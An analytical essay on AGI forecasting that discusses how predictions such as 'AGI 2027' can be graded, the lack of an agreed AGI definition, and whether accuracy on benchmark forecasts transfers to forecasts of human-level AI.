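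A prediction from the year before said that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but the report found neither figure confirmed and graded the prediction a miss. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, argues that this prediction could be fairly judged a failure because it had numbers, whereas people will learn nothing from "AGI 2027" whether they call it right or wrong.

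Borrowing a definition would not help much, because the grader's choice of definition would decide the result. Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, the previous year's edition, observed that AGI had no agreed definition and used the term loosely for machines that could match people. This usage does not specify the tasks, the comparison group or the judge. Chen and colleagues would say that AI met such a standard before the prediction was made, while most of the LEAP panel would probably still deny at the end of 2027 that AI had met it.

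Even a provisional definition can make a forecast checkable. This counts against a defence Lee considers, that "AGI 2027" is more a declaration than a measurement, and that leaving a disputed term undefined could be more honest than picking a definition to suit the date. Another prediction on the same list is that an autonomous AI team will set its own research agenda and beat human-led model research with equal time and computing power. Graders would still have to decide what counts as beating it, but they would at least know what to compare. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to add this precision to Anthropic's forecast afterwards, using Amodei's own description of "powerful AI" and the progress that would have to come first. It is better for forecasters to do this themselves, since they can always disown a critic's version.

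### From benchmark accuracy to AGI dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to find out whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. These would supply the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. This approach works only if people who are right about the milestones also tend to be right about human-level AI.

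The evidence for that link is weak so far. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still give a late date for HLMI if they think benchmarks leave out much of what matters. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree in roughly this way. Their benchmark forecasts could both come true without showing which of them is right about HLMI.

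Past errors in forecasting benchmarks matter more when a long-range forecast depends on similar benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2060 as the date when "advanced AI" would pass a set of tests that included answering questions across many subjects and solving programming problems. They had greatly underestimated progress on similar tests, so they had good reason to move that date earlier. Their doubts about whether AI could replace all human labour may have come from concerns about robots or how slowly companies change, and unexpectedly fast progress on MMLU is much weaker evidence about either.

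Recent results in mathematics are a reason not to assume that the hardest problems will stay hard for AI. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new insight, which they don't. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. AI proved it in November 2026, two months after solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Both results followed years of fairly steady gains on ordinary mathematics tests, but hardly anyone had used those gains to predict breakthroughs of that size. Forecasters could also be wrong to assume that open-ended research will stay hard for AI.

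A good forecasting record deserves more trust when the new question is close to the old ones. People who have been right about coding benchmarks, time horizons and AI revenue deserve some extra trust on when an Automated Coder will arrive. They deserve less on Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would also have to outdo lawyers and doctors at work that few scored forecasts have covered. They deserve even less on HLMI, which includes physical work.
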